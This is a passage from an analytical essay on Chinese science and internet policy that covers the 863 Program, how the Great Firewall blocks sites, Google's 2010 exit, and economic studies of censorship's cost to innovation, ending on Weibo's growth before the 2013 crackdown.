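The Central Committee then limited the campaign against "bourgeois liberalisation" to Party members and ruled that it should not extend to scientific research. Fang moved to the Beijing Astronomical Observatory and kept working on cosmology. Thirty years earlier the Party had sent Shu Xingbei, a similarly outspoken physicist, to build a reservoir. Fang's treatment was much milder and followed the line Deng had drawn in 1978. The Party let him hold any view about the early universe but would not let him run a university while he questioned its rule.

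In June 1989 the army crushed the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Fang took refuge in the American embassy and left the country a year later. Wan Runnan, who headed Stone, a well-known private computer company founded by CAS engineers, had supported the students and fled abroad. Peking University had to send its new students to an army academy for a year. Yet the 863 experts kept to their schedule. The Tsinghua team had finished its design in May, while Tsinghua students were occupying the square, and the Shenyang review took place five months after the killings. The leaders apparently saw no conflict between punishing the protesters and letting engineers run their projects.

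The larger loss was among Chinese who were already abroad. Tens of thousands were studying in the United States, and more than 50,000 Chinese nationals obtained permanent residence there under a law Congress passed in 1992. Some would have stayed anyway for the pay and the laboratories, so nobody can say how many stayed because of the crackdown. The Party's first response, in 1990, made matters worse by requiring most graduates to work for five years, or repay the cost of their education, before they could study abroad at their own expense. In early 1992 Deng said that everyone who had gone abroad to study could come back, whatever their past political attitudes, though he did not offer them the right to criticize the 1989 crackdown once they returned.

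### The weapons programme as a model

The political scientist Evan Feigenbaum traces the 863 Program to China's nuclear weapons program. In *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* (Feigenbaum 1999), he argues that the bomb makers reshaped Beijing's priorities, policies and institutions. In his book *China's Techno-Warriors* (Feigenbaum 2003), he writes that the military approach to technology took shape between 1950 and 1969, when China faced its greatest foreign threats. He finds it paradoxical that this approach survived into a period when the country was perhaps safer than at any time since the 1840s.

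The people involved are good evidence for his view, since four veterans proposed the programme and a fifth ran it. The methods look familiar too. A top leader acted as patron, the programme focused on a few chosen fields, and the experts had wide technical freedom.

Richard Suttmeier, a political scientist who has long studied Chinese science policy, replied that the weapons programme was a poor model because it had left civilian industry backward, and that 863 had many other sources. Wang Daheng's own career illustrates the first point. In the 1960s his optics institute had to supply a large instrument for tracking missile tests. Some colleagues wanted to solve the key technical problems and leave the manufacturing to a factory. Wang argued that no Chinese factory could build anything so precise. The institute therefore did the whole job itself and delivered the instrument on time, but the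 factories learned very little.

The weapons programme held back civilian industry, but by how much is uncertain. In 1978 Deng said that Chinese steelworkers produced only a small percentage of what workers in advanced countries did, and that several hundred million people were still busy growing food. He blamed the radicals of the Cultural Revolution. Central planning also kept laboratories and factories apart, as it did in the Soviet Union, so the effect of the weapons programme is hard to isolate. But China had few good engineers and little high-grade metal, and the missile work left less of both for making machine tools.

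There is also good evidence for Suttmeier's view that the programme had other sources. The Central Committee had endorsed contracts, bidding and peer review a year before the four scientists wrote their letter, and the CIA noted that Chinese officials had modelled some of the 1985 reforms on American practice. Biotechnology and factory automation owed little to the bomb. Feigenbaum explains well who had the standing to get Deng's attention, but Suttmeier better explains how the programme used its money. The dispute also affects how much the history can prove, because if 863 was simply the bomb programme continued by the same people, the two successes are closer to one precedent than to two.

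### What 863 produced

Chinese accounts give the programme generous credit. Liu credits it with laying the foundation for the Shenzhou spacecraft, the J-20 fighter, high-speed rail, 5G and hybrid rice, among other things. Farmers were already growing hybrid rice in the 1970s, so 863 can only have improved it. Kankanews credits it with the Beijing particle collider, but construction of the collider began in 1984, two years before the letter that proposed the programme.

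The case is stronger for computers and space. The programme paid for the early Dawning machines, which started a line of Chinese supercomputers. China Daily's *Programs origin began at symposium in Hebei* gives the programme's two goals in space as large rockets with reusable craft, and a space station. Experts prepared the choice of spacecraft by comparing small shuttles with simpler capsules for several years, but the Politburo's Standing Committee made it in 1992, when it approved a crewed programme based on a capsule. The leaders funded that programme separately, with far more money, and China completed its space station in 2022.

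By 2001 some 40,000 scientists were taking part in 863. If all of them had taken part from the start, the 5.7 billion yuan would have come to less than 10,000 yuan a year for each. Spending on that scale could keep teams together and up to date with foreign work, roughly what the four scientists had asked for, but it could not have built a modern chip industry.

Expert review did not always work. In 2003 Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented a signal-processing chip called Hanxin as a Chinese invention. A panel of eminent specialists praised it, and he received state research money, some of it from 863, before an investigation exposed the fraud in 2006. In 2010 the biologists Yigong Shi and Yi Rao wrote in the journal *Science* that large state grants in China often depended less on good research than on connections with officials and the experts those officials favoured.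 They were writing about state research funding in general, but 863 used the same kind of committees. In 2016 the government merged the programme into a new system of national research plans and handed grant management to specialised agencies.

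## Filtering the internet while promoting internet companies

Officials had chosen the experts who ran the 863 Program, but the internet was harder to manage because its users were the general public. The Party responded with filtering, which means admitting a technology but blocking some of its uses. A Chinese company could sell goods, run games or host discussions online as long as it kept certain subjects out, and the state blocked foreign sites that did not. Meanwhile, the government built networks and let private entrepreneurs get rich from businesses that used them.

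### The dictator's dilemma

Many Western politicians thought this combination was impossible. In *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a 1986 speech in Paris, the American secretary of state George Shultz said that communist governments faced "an agonizing choice". They could grant the freedoms that new technology required, or fall even further behind the West. Shultz argued that innovation depended on access to information, so countries that locked up their photocopiers were unlikely to innovate much. But if they let the technology in, they might lose control over what people read and watched. He called China's reforms a "fascinating test" of whether a closed society could be opened.

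This idea became known as the dictator's dilemma. Political scientists also use the phrase for Ronald Wintrobe's separate point that repression hides discontent from the ruler, which Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) examine in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*

Kedzie (1995), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, scored each country from 0 to 16 on its connections to four email networks, relative to population, and compared the scores with ratings of political freedom. Connectivity predicted democracy better than income or schooling did, and each extra point was associated with a democracy rating about 5% higher. He found no support for the idea that democracy had led to the connections. He concluded that governments would risk their economic growth by suppressing the technology. But his data came from 1993, when hardly any authoritarian country had given the public access to a network,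 so he could not test what would happen if one did.

In March 2000, President Bill Clinton used a version of the argument to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). In his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000), he wished the Chinese government luck in cracking down on the internet and compared the effort to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

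Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas of the Carnegie Endowment disagreed in *The Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes* (2001). They pointed out that a government could shape the network as it grew as well as restrict its use. Cuba limited who could go online, while China promoted wide access and relied on filtering, monitoring and fear. They expected this to work in the short to medium term and left open whether it would work in the long term.

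China has since shown that a regime does not have to choose. It had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and the Party was still firmly in power. Chinese officials found that they could allow some uses of the technology and block others, whereas Shultz had assumed that a government would have to accept or reject it as a whole. Kedzie's weaker claim, that control hurts the economy, could still be true, because an economy can grow quickly and still innovate less than it would have without control.

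### How the Great Firewall stops a request

Suppose a student in Chengdu types YouTube's address into a browser. The computer needs the numerical address of YouTube's servers, so it sends a request to a directory server. Most of these requests are unencrypted, so devices at China's border can read them. When a request contains a forbidden name, the devices send back a false address. The computer accepts whichever answer arrives first, which is usually the false one, and the browser then tries to contact a machine unrelated to YouTube. Using a directory server inside China does not help, because that server has to send its own request abroad and passes on the false address it receives.

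If the student already has the right number, routers at the border can block the site by address. They discard everything sent to that number, and the browser waits until it times out. This method is crude because it may also block many unrelated sites that share the number at a large hosting company, and the owner of a blocked site can move it to a new number.

If the number is not on the list, the browser connects and names the site it wants. On an unencrypted connection, the border devices can read the request and the page. Encryption hides the page, but browsers normally send the site's name in plain text before the encryption begins. When the devices detect a forbidden name, they send each computer forged messages that appear to come from the other and end the connection. For some sites, the devices then discard further attempts to connect for up to 350 seconds, according to *Measuring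 the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024).

Hoang and Feamster tested 1.02 billion domain names over 20 months. They found that the firewall blocked 943,000 domains on unencrypted connections but only 55,000 on encrypted ones, which take more computing power to inspect. An earlier study, *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), found 311,000 domains that triggered false lookup answers.

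The lists differ enough to leave gaps. The site geti2p.net was on the lists for lookups and unencrypted connections but not the list for encrypted ones, so anyone who knew its numerical address could still open it. The firewall has also blocked too much. A rule against names containing "torproject.org", the site of an anonymity network, also blocked mentorproject.org. Such broad rules blocked more than 41,000 harmless sites before the operators corrected them.

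Many users get around the firewall with virtual private networks (VPNs) and other proxies, which fetch forbidden pages through an unblocked server abroad. When a connection looks suspicious, the firewall contacts the server to check whether it responds like a proxy. But the firewall's devices sit at the national border and do not inspect traffic that stays within China (Wu, Zohaib et al., *A Wall Behind A Wall*, 2025).

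### Licences, liability and real names

Filtering at the border may miss posts on Chinese forums, so the authorities make the company that runs a forum responsible for what users post there. The State Council established this approach in September 2000 with rules that required commercial websites to get a licence and non-commercial ones to register. The rules banned nine kinds of content, including anything that harmed national unity, spread rumours or disturbed social order. A company that found such content had to stop transmitting it immediately, keep a record and report it. Forum operators also had to store users' posts for 60 days and hand them over if the authorities asked. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

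Liability shifted most of the work and cost of censorship to the companies. It also meant officials did not have to say exactly what they would tolerate. A company loses very little by deleting a harmless post but may lose its licence for leaving up a forbidden one. Companies therefore had good reason to delete more than the rules required. They hired moderators and drew up their own lists of sensitive words.

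China's internet companies also enforce the licence rules on one another. Hoang and Feamster rented machines from the cloud services of Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest. Both services intercepted requests for unregistered sites and tried to send the visitor to a warning page. Alibaba did this for 7.8 million domains and Tencent for 6.8 million. These totals are several times larger than the firewall's blocklists, but most of the sites were probably intercepted only because they lacked a registration, not because of their content.

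In December 2012 the national legislature ordered companies to collect users' real identities before providing internet access or letting them publish. Users could still appear under a pseudonym, but the company knew who they were and could tell the police. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 repeated the requirement. In *Yaqiu Wang on Surveillance, Censorship, and Emerging Technologies in the PRC* (Feinberg, Wang and Patja, 2026), the human rights advocate Yaqiu Wang says that people take for granted that whatever they say online is recorded.

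Companies can also censor private messages. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, who sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The joke appeared on the user's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it. Censoring a message this way requires access to Tencent's servers, which a device at the border does not have.

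The party therefore relies more on domestic controls, but these depend on the firewall. Tencent's moderators cannot delete messages on WhatsApp or Signal. Because the firewall blocks those services, most people in China use WeChat, and so do relatives abroad who want to talk to them.

### Networks, users and foreign money

The government first promoted computer networks as a tool of administration. Its "Golden Projects", begun in 1993, connected ministries and state companies, partly so that Beijing could supervise them better. The same year, physicists at a CAS institute set up a direct link to Stanford University. Two ministries then fought over who should run the internet. In 1996 the State Council created a committee to coordinate policy, and the committee decided who could operate the few main networks. This gave the industry a clearer structure and made filtering much more practical,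 because foreign traffic had to pass through a few state-approved gateways.

Official surveys counted 620,000 internet users in October 1997 and 22.5 million at the end of 2000, although Kalathil and Boas note that international sources put the 2000 figure closer to 17 million. By the end of 2006 there were 137 million.

Start-ups needed capital to serve all these people. State banks preferred to lend to state companies, and the domestic stock exchanges were largely closed to firms without profits. Foreign investors were willing to provide the money, but Chinese rules barred them from owning internet companies. Lawyers got around the ban with a structure later called the variable interest entity, which the news portal Sina used to list its shares in New York in April 2000:

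- Chinese citizens, usually the founders, own the company in China that holds the licence.
- Foreign investors buy shares in a different company, typically registered in the Cayman Islands.
- The offshore company sets up a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with the licence holder.
- These contracts give the subsidiary the profits and effective control of the business.

Foreign shareholders therefore owned no part of the licensed company, and a Chinese court might have refused to enforce the contracts. Regulators knew about the structure but neither clearly approved nor banned it for about two decades. The South African media group Naspers bought nearly half of Tencent in 2001, and Yahoo paid $1 billion and handed over its Chinese business for about 40% of Alibaba in 2005.

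The Party had relaxed its control over money but still controlled who held the licence. Foreigners could finance a Chinese platform, but its legal owner was a Chinese citizen whom the authorities could summon or detain. This structure survived China's entry into the WTO. The American trade representative had promised in *USTR Barshefsky Remarks to Asia Society on China WTO Accession* that foreign businesses could take part in Chinese telecommunications and the internet. China then allowed foreigners to own up to half of many internet services but granted them few licences.

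### Google in China, 2006 to 2010

Google began offering Chinese-language search in 2000, using servers outside China. The Chinese authorities blocked the site for about two weeks in 2002. After that it was often slow, and in 2006 Google told Congress that the site was unreachable for users in China about 10% of the time.

In January 2006 Google launched Google.cn, a site inside China that left out forbidden results and told users when it had done so. No official gave Google a complete list of what to remove, so its engineers put a computer in China, tried one site after another and left out those the firewall blocked. Google kept its email and blogging services out of the country so that the police could not demand users' data from it there. Yahoo had given the police information about the journalist Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005.

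On 12 January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property, and that one of their main aims was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. Google said it would no longer censor its results, even if that meant closing Google.cn. At the time Google had about a third of the Chinese search market, while its Chinese rival Baidu had well over half. The government replied that foreign companies had to obey Chinese law.

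On 22 March 2010 Google began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google had stopped censoring results, but the firewall cut the connection when a mainland user searched for a forbidden term. The authorities renewed Google's licence in July, after the company replaced the automatic redirect with a link that users had to click. In 2014 they blocked nearly all of Google's services.

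The officials made no exception for Google, the world's leading search company, although leaders had spared physicists in 1957. China had no one to replace Qian Sanqiang and his colleagues, but by 2010 it had Baidu. Google's departure therefore shows little about what the Party would have done without a domestic search engine.

### Whether blocking created China's internet companies

Baidu gained from Google's departure, and many people think the firewall created China's internet industry in the same way. Their argument assumes three things: that American companies would otherwise have won the Chinese market, as they had won most others; that China blocked them early enough to prevent this; and that Chinese companies succeeded because their rivals were absent. The timing of the blocks is the easiest of these to check.

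| Service | Chinese company | Foreign rival | When China blocked the rival | Position before the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace | Taobao (Alibaba) | eBay | Never | Taobao overtook eBay within about three years of its launch in 2003 |
| Messaging on computers | QQ (Tencent) | MSN Messenger | Never | QQ led |
| Search | Baidu | Google | Briefly in 2002, almost completely in 2014 | Baidu led well before 2010 |
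| Messaging on phones | WeChat (Tencent) | WhatsApp | 2017 | WeChat had more than 900 million users |
| Video | Youku, Tudou | YouTube | 2009 | Both Chinese sites were already large |
| Microblogging | Weibo (Sina) | Twitter | July 2009 | Weibo launched the following month |

Alibaba and Tencent do not fit the argument well. eBay charged sellers fees, but Alibaba's marketplace, Taobao, did not. Alibaba's payment service also held a buyer's money until the goods arrived, which helped strangers trust each other. eBay handed its Chinese site to a local partner in 2006, although nobody had blocked it.

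The firewall could hurt a site without blocking it. In 2004 eBay moved its Chinese site onto its global system in the United States, so pages had to cross the border and loaded more slowly. Google had the same problem before 2006. The blocks of 2009 probably mattered more for microblogging and later social media companies, which never had to compete at home with Twitter, Facebook or YouTube.

Local internet companies in other countries have succeeded without growing up behind a national firewall. In South Korea, Naver led Google in search and KakaoTalk became the main messaging service. In Russia, Yandex beat Google, and the social network VKontakte beat Facebook years before the government blocked Facebook in 2022. Seznam long led the search market in the Czech Republic, a country of only about 10 million people. These cases show that local firms can win by starting early and knowing the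 language and the customers.

But these countries produced a few strong companies each, while China produced a domestic leader in nearly every major service. India also has more than a billion people and many good engineers, but it left its market largely open, and Google, YouTube and WhatsApp came to dominate it. A large population was evidently not enough to produce domestic leaders like China's. The firewall cannot explain the whole difference, though, because India was also poorer and its people came online later.

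China's early successes in shopping and messaging therefore did not require blocking, but blocking probably helped China build such a complete domestic internet industry. The licence and liability rules may have protected Chinese companies at least as much as blocking did. They also applied to foreign companies that China never blocked, and Google's experience shows how much trouble they could cause at a foreign company's headquarters.

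This protection may have been largely a by-product of censorship. YouTube became unavailable in China in March 2009, after footage that appeared to show police beating Tibetans spread on the site. China blocked Facebook and Twitter that July, during deadly ethnic riots in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The timing suggests that officials were trying to stop the spread of information.

### The Geedge leak and the rules of 2026

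The industry that grew under these controls includes companies that sell censorship. On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of internal files from one of them, Geedge Networks, appeared online. According to Mingshi Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, it was the largest leak of internal documents in the firewall's history. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall. Many of its engineers came from the MESA Lab, part of a CAS institute.

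Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecom operators install to inspect and block traffic. Other software lets officials search the records the gateway collects. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes a project in Xinjiang that maps people's contacts and sends an alert when a targeted person changes SIM cards, calls abroad or uses a circumvention tool.

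The files also suggest that censorship is becoming less centralised. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* reports that Geedge built systems separate from the national firewall in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. Wu and colleagues had already found a provincial firewall in Henan, which cumulatively blocked 4.2 million domains, more than five times as many as the national one. At one point it blocked every address ending in ".com.au", the usual ending for Australian companies. Wu and colleagues found nothing similar when they tested servers in six other places, including Nanjing in Jiangsu. This does not necessarily contradict the leak, because Global Voices describes the Jiangsu project as a system for detecting scams. The researchers also tested only encrypted connections from commercial data centres, so they could have missed other kinds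 of filtering.

Geedge has sold its equipment to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country that researchers have not identified. In Myanmar it helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) explains that foreign clients can choose which circumvention tools to block. Geedge also pools the addresses of proxy servers found in any client country, so a server exposed in Pakistan can quickly be added to a blocklist in Ethiopia. Tong and Cai write that Beijing is "systematically equipping" foreign governments, but they acknowledge that the leaked files contain no explicit state directives and little about prices. The files are strong evidence of a close partnership between a state laboratory and a company, but weaker evidence that the leadership ordered the exports.

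Inside China, platforms now use AI to scan text, pictures and video, and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Law points out that the more people censor themselves or use coded language, the harder the software is to train, because companies have fewer examples of dissent. Some words are also too common to ban. Yaqiu Wang says people now suspect that even an unexplained "him" refers to Xi.

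Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine for a company that fails to stop forbidden information from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. They also added an article in which the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen monitoring of AI's risks.

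## What information controls cost innovation, and what they brought

China's internet industry grew quickly behind the Great Firewall, but filtering could still have made Chinese companies and scientists less inventive than they would otherwise have been. Growth figures cannot settle this, because nobody can observe a China that never had a firewall. Economists have instead studied individual changes, especially the loss of Google, by comparing people who depended on it with similar people who did not.

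Researchers treat Google's withdrawal from China in 2010 and the block of nearly all its services in June 2014 as natural experiments. Researchers did not arrange these events, which affected some people more than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. For example, the dispute between Google and the government was not about patents.

### A worked example

Suppose some Chinese companies relied on foreign patents before 2010 and others did not. These invented figures give the average number of patents each kind of company filed per year.

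| Companies | Before 2010 | After 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on foreign patents | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Did not | 15 | 21 | +6 |

After Google left, the first group's annual patent filings rose from 20 to 22, while the second group's rose by six. If the first group would otherwise have grown as much, it would have filed 26 a year, so the estimated loss is four patents a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would miss the loss, because its filings rose.

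The method removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as an economic boom. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend before the event, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

### Companies and inventors

Kong, Lin and colleagues, in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, used citations of foreign patents to identify companies that had relied on foreign knowledge before the 2010 exit. After the exit, these companies produced fewer and weaker inventions than others, and the gap persisted. It was wider in industries dominated by foreign technology, in regions with local web filters, and among companies with few other sources of foreign information.

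Their online appendix includes a check that moves the event to 2012 and covers 4,146 company-years. In that check, exposed companies with many patents filed roughly 29% fewer patents than the comparison predicts. The appendix also shows why Baidu was a poor replacement. When the researchers searched for the number of an American patent, Google returned pages about the patent. Baidu treated the number as a parcel-tracking code in one search and as an amount of money to convert in another.

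A company can cite patents only in its own filings, so the exposed companies were already active inventors. Some might have slowed down anyway while newcomers caught up, which would produce a gap even if losing Google had no effect. But that would not easily explain why the gap was wider in regions with local filters, so lost information probably accounts for at least part of it.

The 2010 date also complicates the finding, because people on the mainland could still run many searches on Google's Hong Kong site after that, and a patent number would rarely have triggered the firewall. Either a fairly small inconvenience did a lot of damage, or something else caused some of the measured effect.

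Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, avoided this problem by studying whether the block of June 2014 changed how inventors searched for ideas. They matched patents filed in the United States by inventors in China with similar ones from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to their own fields, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000, relative to the others.

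This design compares China with its neighbours, so it could pick up anything else that changed only in China around 2014. For example, if Chinese companies had started sending weaker inventions to the American patent office, the average value would have fallen even with Google available. But the drop in distant searching was smaller for inventors with many collaborators, who could ask a colleague instead, and larger in fields close to basic science. Both patterns fit a loss of information better than a general decline in quality. The sample leaves out inventors who filed only in China, who may have relied less on foreign knowledge.

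Investors also lost information, an economic cost that patent counts don't measure. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020) found in *Panda Games* that after Google left, Chinese companies with foreign operations issued rosier annual reports than purely domestic ones. Their share prices became less informative, and insiders could sell stock at a higher price.

### Scientists' access to foreign research

Just before Google's 2010 exit from mainland China, *Nature* surveyed almost 800 researchers in China, and more than 80% said they used Google to find academic papers. *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) cites this survey and examines how the exit affected research output. It focuses on economists, who need little equipment and publish mostly in journals, and compares 1,141 in mainland China with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan from 2007 to 2017.

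The mainland economists' output fell by about 28% relative to the others, with credit for each paper divided among its co-authors. Their citations fell by about 30%. On average, each economist lost 0.08 of a paper and about two citations per year. Economists with foreign co-authors lost less, around 20% of their output. The quarter whose earlier work had been cited most lost almost 40%, presumably because they had depended most on recent foreign work.

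Output dropped in the first year after the exit, which is a little suspicious because an economics paper often takes a year or more to pass review. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that economists struggled to answer referees' late requests, which would have held up nearly finished papers. The effect fades over time in the data, so it looks more like a delay than a lasting loss, although Hussinger and Palladini warn that China's economists could fall permanently behind.

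The sample is also narrow because it excludes people who moved between countries, held posts in two places, or had not published both before and after 2010. Hussinger and Palladini acknowledge that it may over-represent less successful scholars. They think the harm could be greater in laboratory sciences, where researchers also need news about equipment, but they did not test this.

The Party could have softened the loss by giving leading universities approved access to Google, much as it had let the hydrogen bomb theorists read the *New York Times* in the 1960s. If it granted such access, this did not help economists at the universities in the state's two elite programmes, who lost about as much as everyone else. Scientists complained, and China Digital Times carried one academic's remark that it was very hard to lead the world in research without knowing what other countries had achieved.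 Xi had just told the country's researchers to make China one of the most innovative societies by 2020.

### How students used an uncensored internet

The studies of Google measure how much filtering hindered people looking for foreign knowledge. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people without such a need would look for forbidden news if they could. From 2015 to 2017 they ran an experiment with students in Beijing, about 1,400 of them according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy. Two-thirds, chosen at random, received 18 months of free access to a tool for getting around the firewall. For the first four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign sites and then quizzes on the news with small cash prizes.

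Fewer than 5% of the students who received only the tool used it to read foreign news. Those who also received the newsletters and quizzes went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to spending 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. Most students seem to have avoided foreign news because they underestimated its value to them, not because they disliked it.

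Reading it lowered their trust in the government by 21.3% and made them more pessimistic about the economy. It also made them 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. The Party wants to keep its scientists, and this last result means that opening the internet could have encouraged some of them to leave. However, students who plan to study abroad may not leave for good. Many of the scientists who built China's bomb had studied abroad and returned.

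The news did not spread far. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate who did not read foreign news was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about the event correctly. Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model and concluded that censorship might survive even if many more people gained uncensored access. Students at Beijing universities are better educated than most Chinese people, so the figures may not hold for the wider population. But if even these students rarely looked for foreign news, most other people probably would not look for it either.

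### The Instagram block of 2014

People behaved differently when the authorities took away something they already used. On 29 September 2014, the third day of mass sit-ins in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. In a sample of posts tagged with a location, the number of people posting from the mainland each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining users, about half, had to get around the firewall to post. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

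The same tools opened every other blocked site. The number of new Twitter accounts in the sample from China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. The newcomers at first followed mostly entertainers and sports figures, but by their second day they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the Tiananmen crackdown.

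When people get around a block to keep an old habit, they also gain access to political material they had never looked for. Political scientists call this a gateway effect. A rough calculation suggests that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram after the block. The range is wide because only a few per cent of users tag their location, and they may not be typical. Wikipedia's figures include readers outside the mainland.

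Instagram's users went looking for a way past the block because they were already in the habit of using the site, while the Beijing students had been given a tool but had no habit that required it. Tightening censorship slowly therefore probably weakens the Party's control less than suddenly blocking something popular. The Instagram block also affects the estimates for Google, since anyone who installed a VPN to look at photographs could also use it to search for patents. The 8% loss that Zheng and Wang measured is what remained after some inventors had bypassed the block on Google.

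### Police demand for facial recognition

The Party's desire for control can also lead it to fund new technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether political unrest led Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduced later unrest, and whether the suppliers became more innovative. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

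Beraja and colleagues found that police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations when unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation). But a third factor, such as rapid local growth, could cause both unrest and spending, so they also used the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest but gives the police no direct reason to buy software.

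This test gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because weather alone did not predict unrest well and was useful only when combined with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The method also involves a random step, and when the researchers repeated it 100 times, the median result was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

The purchases seem to have curbed unrest. Weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as much effect where they had also bought more cameras. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect came from police use rather than from good local administration in general.

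The suppliers gained as well. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers such as shops. Police contracts probably helped because they gave companies money and access to huge sets of images, and companies could reuse what they learned from the images in other products. Companies that won contracts from non-police agencies in the same places gained less.

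Police contracts in places with little unrest also stimulated commercial software, though perhaps slightly less, so this benefit did not depend on the Party's fear of unrest. It came from the state being a large customer with a lot of data. The study counts registered products, which can include modest improvements, so a 48.6% increase in software does not imply an equal increase in progress.

Police contracts also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export. Beraja and colleagues took most of their export data from a bibliography on government purchases of AI surveillance, so many of the foreign customers probably wanted the technology for control as well. They found no sign that other facial-recognition companies suffered, but they could not test whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI or other fields. They do not claim that repression is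 the main source of Chinese innovation in AI.

### Marginal and total cost

The research on Google measures only the loss from adding one more restriction to those already in place. It does not measure the total loss, which is the difference between China as it is and a China with no information controls. Other blocks and domestic censorship had existed for years by 2014, so Zheng and Wang estimated only what inventors lost when one more service disappeared.

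The worked example shows why such results cannot reveal the total cost of the controls. Suppose the older controls had cost every company three patents a year throughout the period. Every number in the table would already include that loss, and the estimate would still be four. A comparison with Japan or Taiwan has the same limit, because it detects only what changed in China in 2014 and misses what had been absent since 2000. It cannot count research projects that nobody proposed for fear of trouble, or companies that founders started in California instead.

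Adding up the results would not give a reliable total cost either. A 28% drop in economists' papers and an 8% drop in the value of patents measure different things, and the effects of the 2010 exit and the 2014 block overlap. Some of the losses also fade as people adapt. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, has estimated how much Chinese censorship costs Google in search and Amazon in cloud computing, but these are American companies' losses, and Chinese rivals may have gained part of the business.

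Filtering and surveillance were separate policies, so the gains from facial recognition do not cancel the losses from filtering. The police could have bought just as many cameras if Google had stayed. Surveillance gave money and data to the companies that supplied the Party with tools of control. Filtering deprived inventors of foreign knowledge, and the evidence of harm is strongest for people who needed to know what foreigners had discovered.

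Officials can also see the gains more easily than the losses. A police bureau knows how many cameras it has bought and which company supplied them. An inventor who never finds a useful foreign patent may not know it exists, and so can't report the loss to the officials who decide what to block.

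## Weibo's growth and the 2013 crackdown

The Party let Chinese microblogs, which carry short public posts, spread for about four years before it cracked down on their most influential users. Officials can filter out only what they already recognise as a threat, and they were slow to recognise this one. The episode is an example of delayed control, in which the authorities let a service spread and restrict it once its political effect becomes visible.

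Entrapment could produce the same sequence of events, with officials encouraging people to speak in order to identify critics, as the Party did in the last weeks of its 1957 invitation. Regulatory lag could also produce it, if officials want to restrict a service from the start but have not yet written the rules or agreed on who should enforce them.

If Weibo's openness was a trap, there should be evidence of invitations to speak and punishments for old posts. If it was due to lag, the authorities would have tightened control as soon as they were able to, whether or not anything had happened to prompt it. If it was delayed control, they would already have been able to restrict the service, but would have left it mostly open and acted after political shocks.

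### From the Ürümqi riots to the Wenzhou crash

The first Chinese microblogs, including Fanfou and Jiwai, opened in 2007 and grew slowly. After the Ürümqi riots of July 2009, the government closed most of them and blocked Twitter. Sina, which already ran a licensed news portal, launched Weibo the next month into an almost empty market. The number of Chinese microblog users rose from 63 million at the end of 2010 to 195 million by mid-2011 (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017, *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*).

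Weibo had more than 500 million registered accounts by the end of 2012, but in the prospectus for its share listing, Weibo (2014) counted only 96.7 million monthly users that December. The *People's Daily* reported that over 3,300 "Big Vs", prominent users whose accounts carried a V for "verified", had more than a million followers each.

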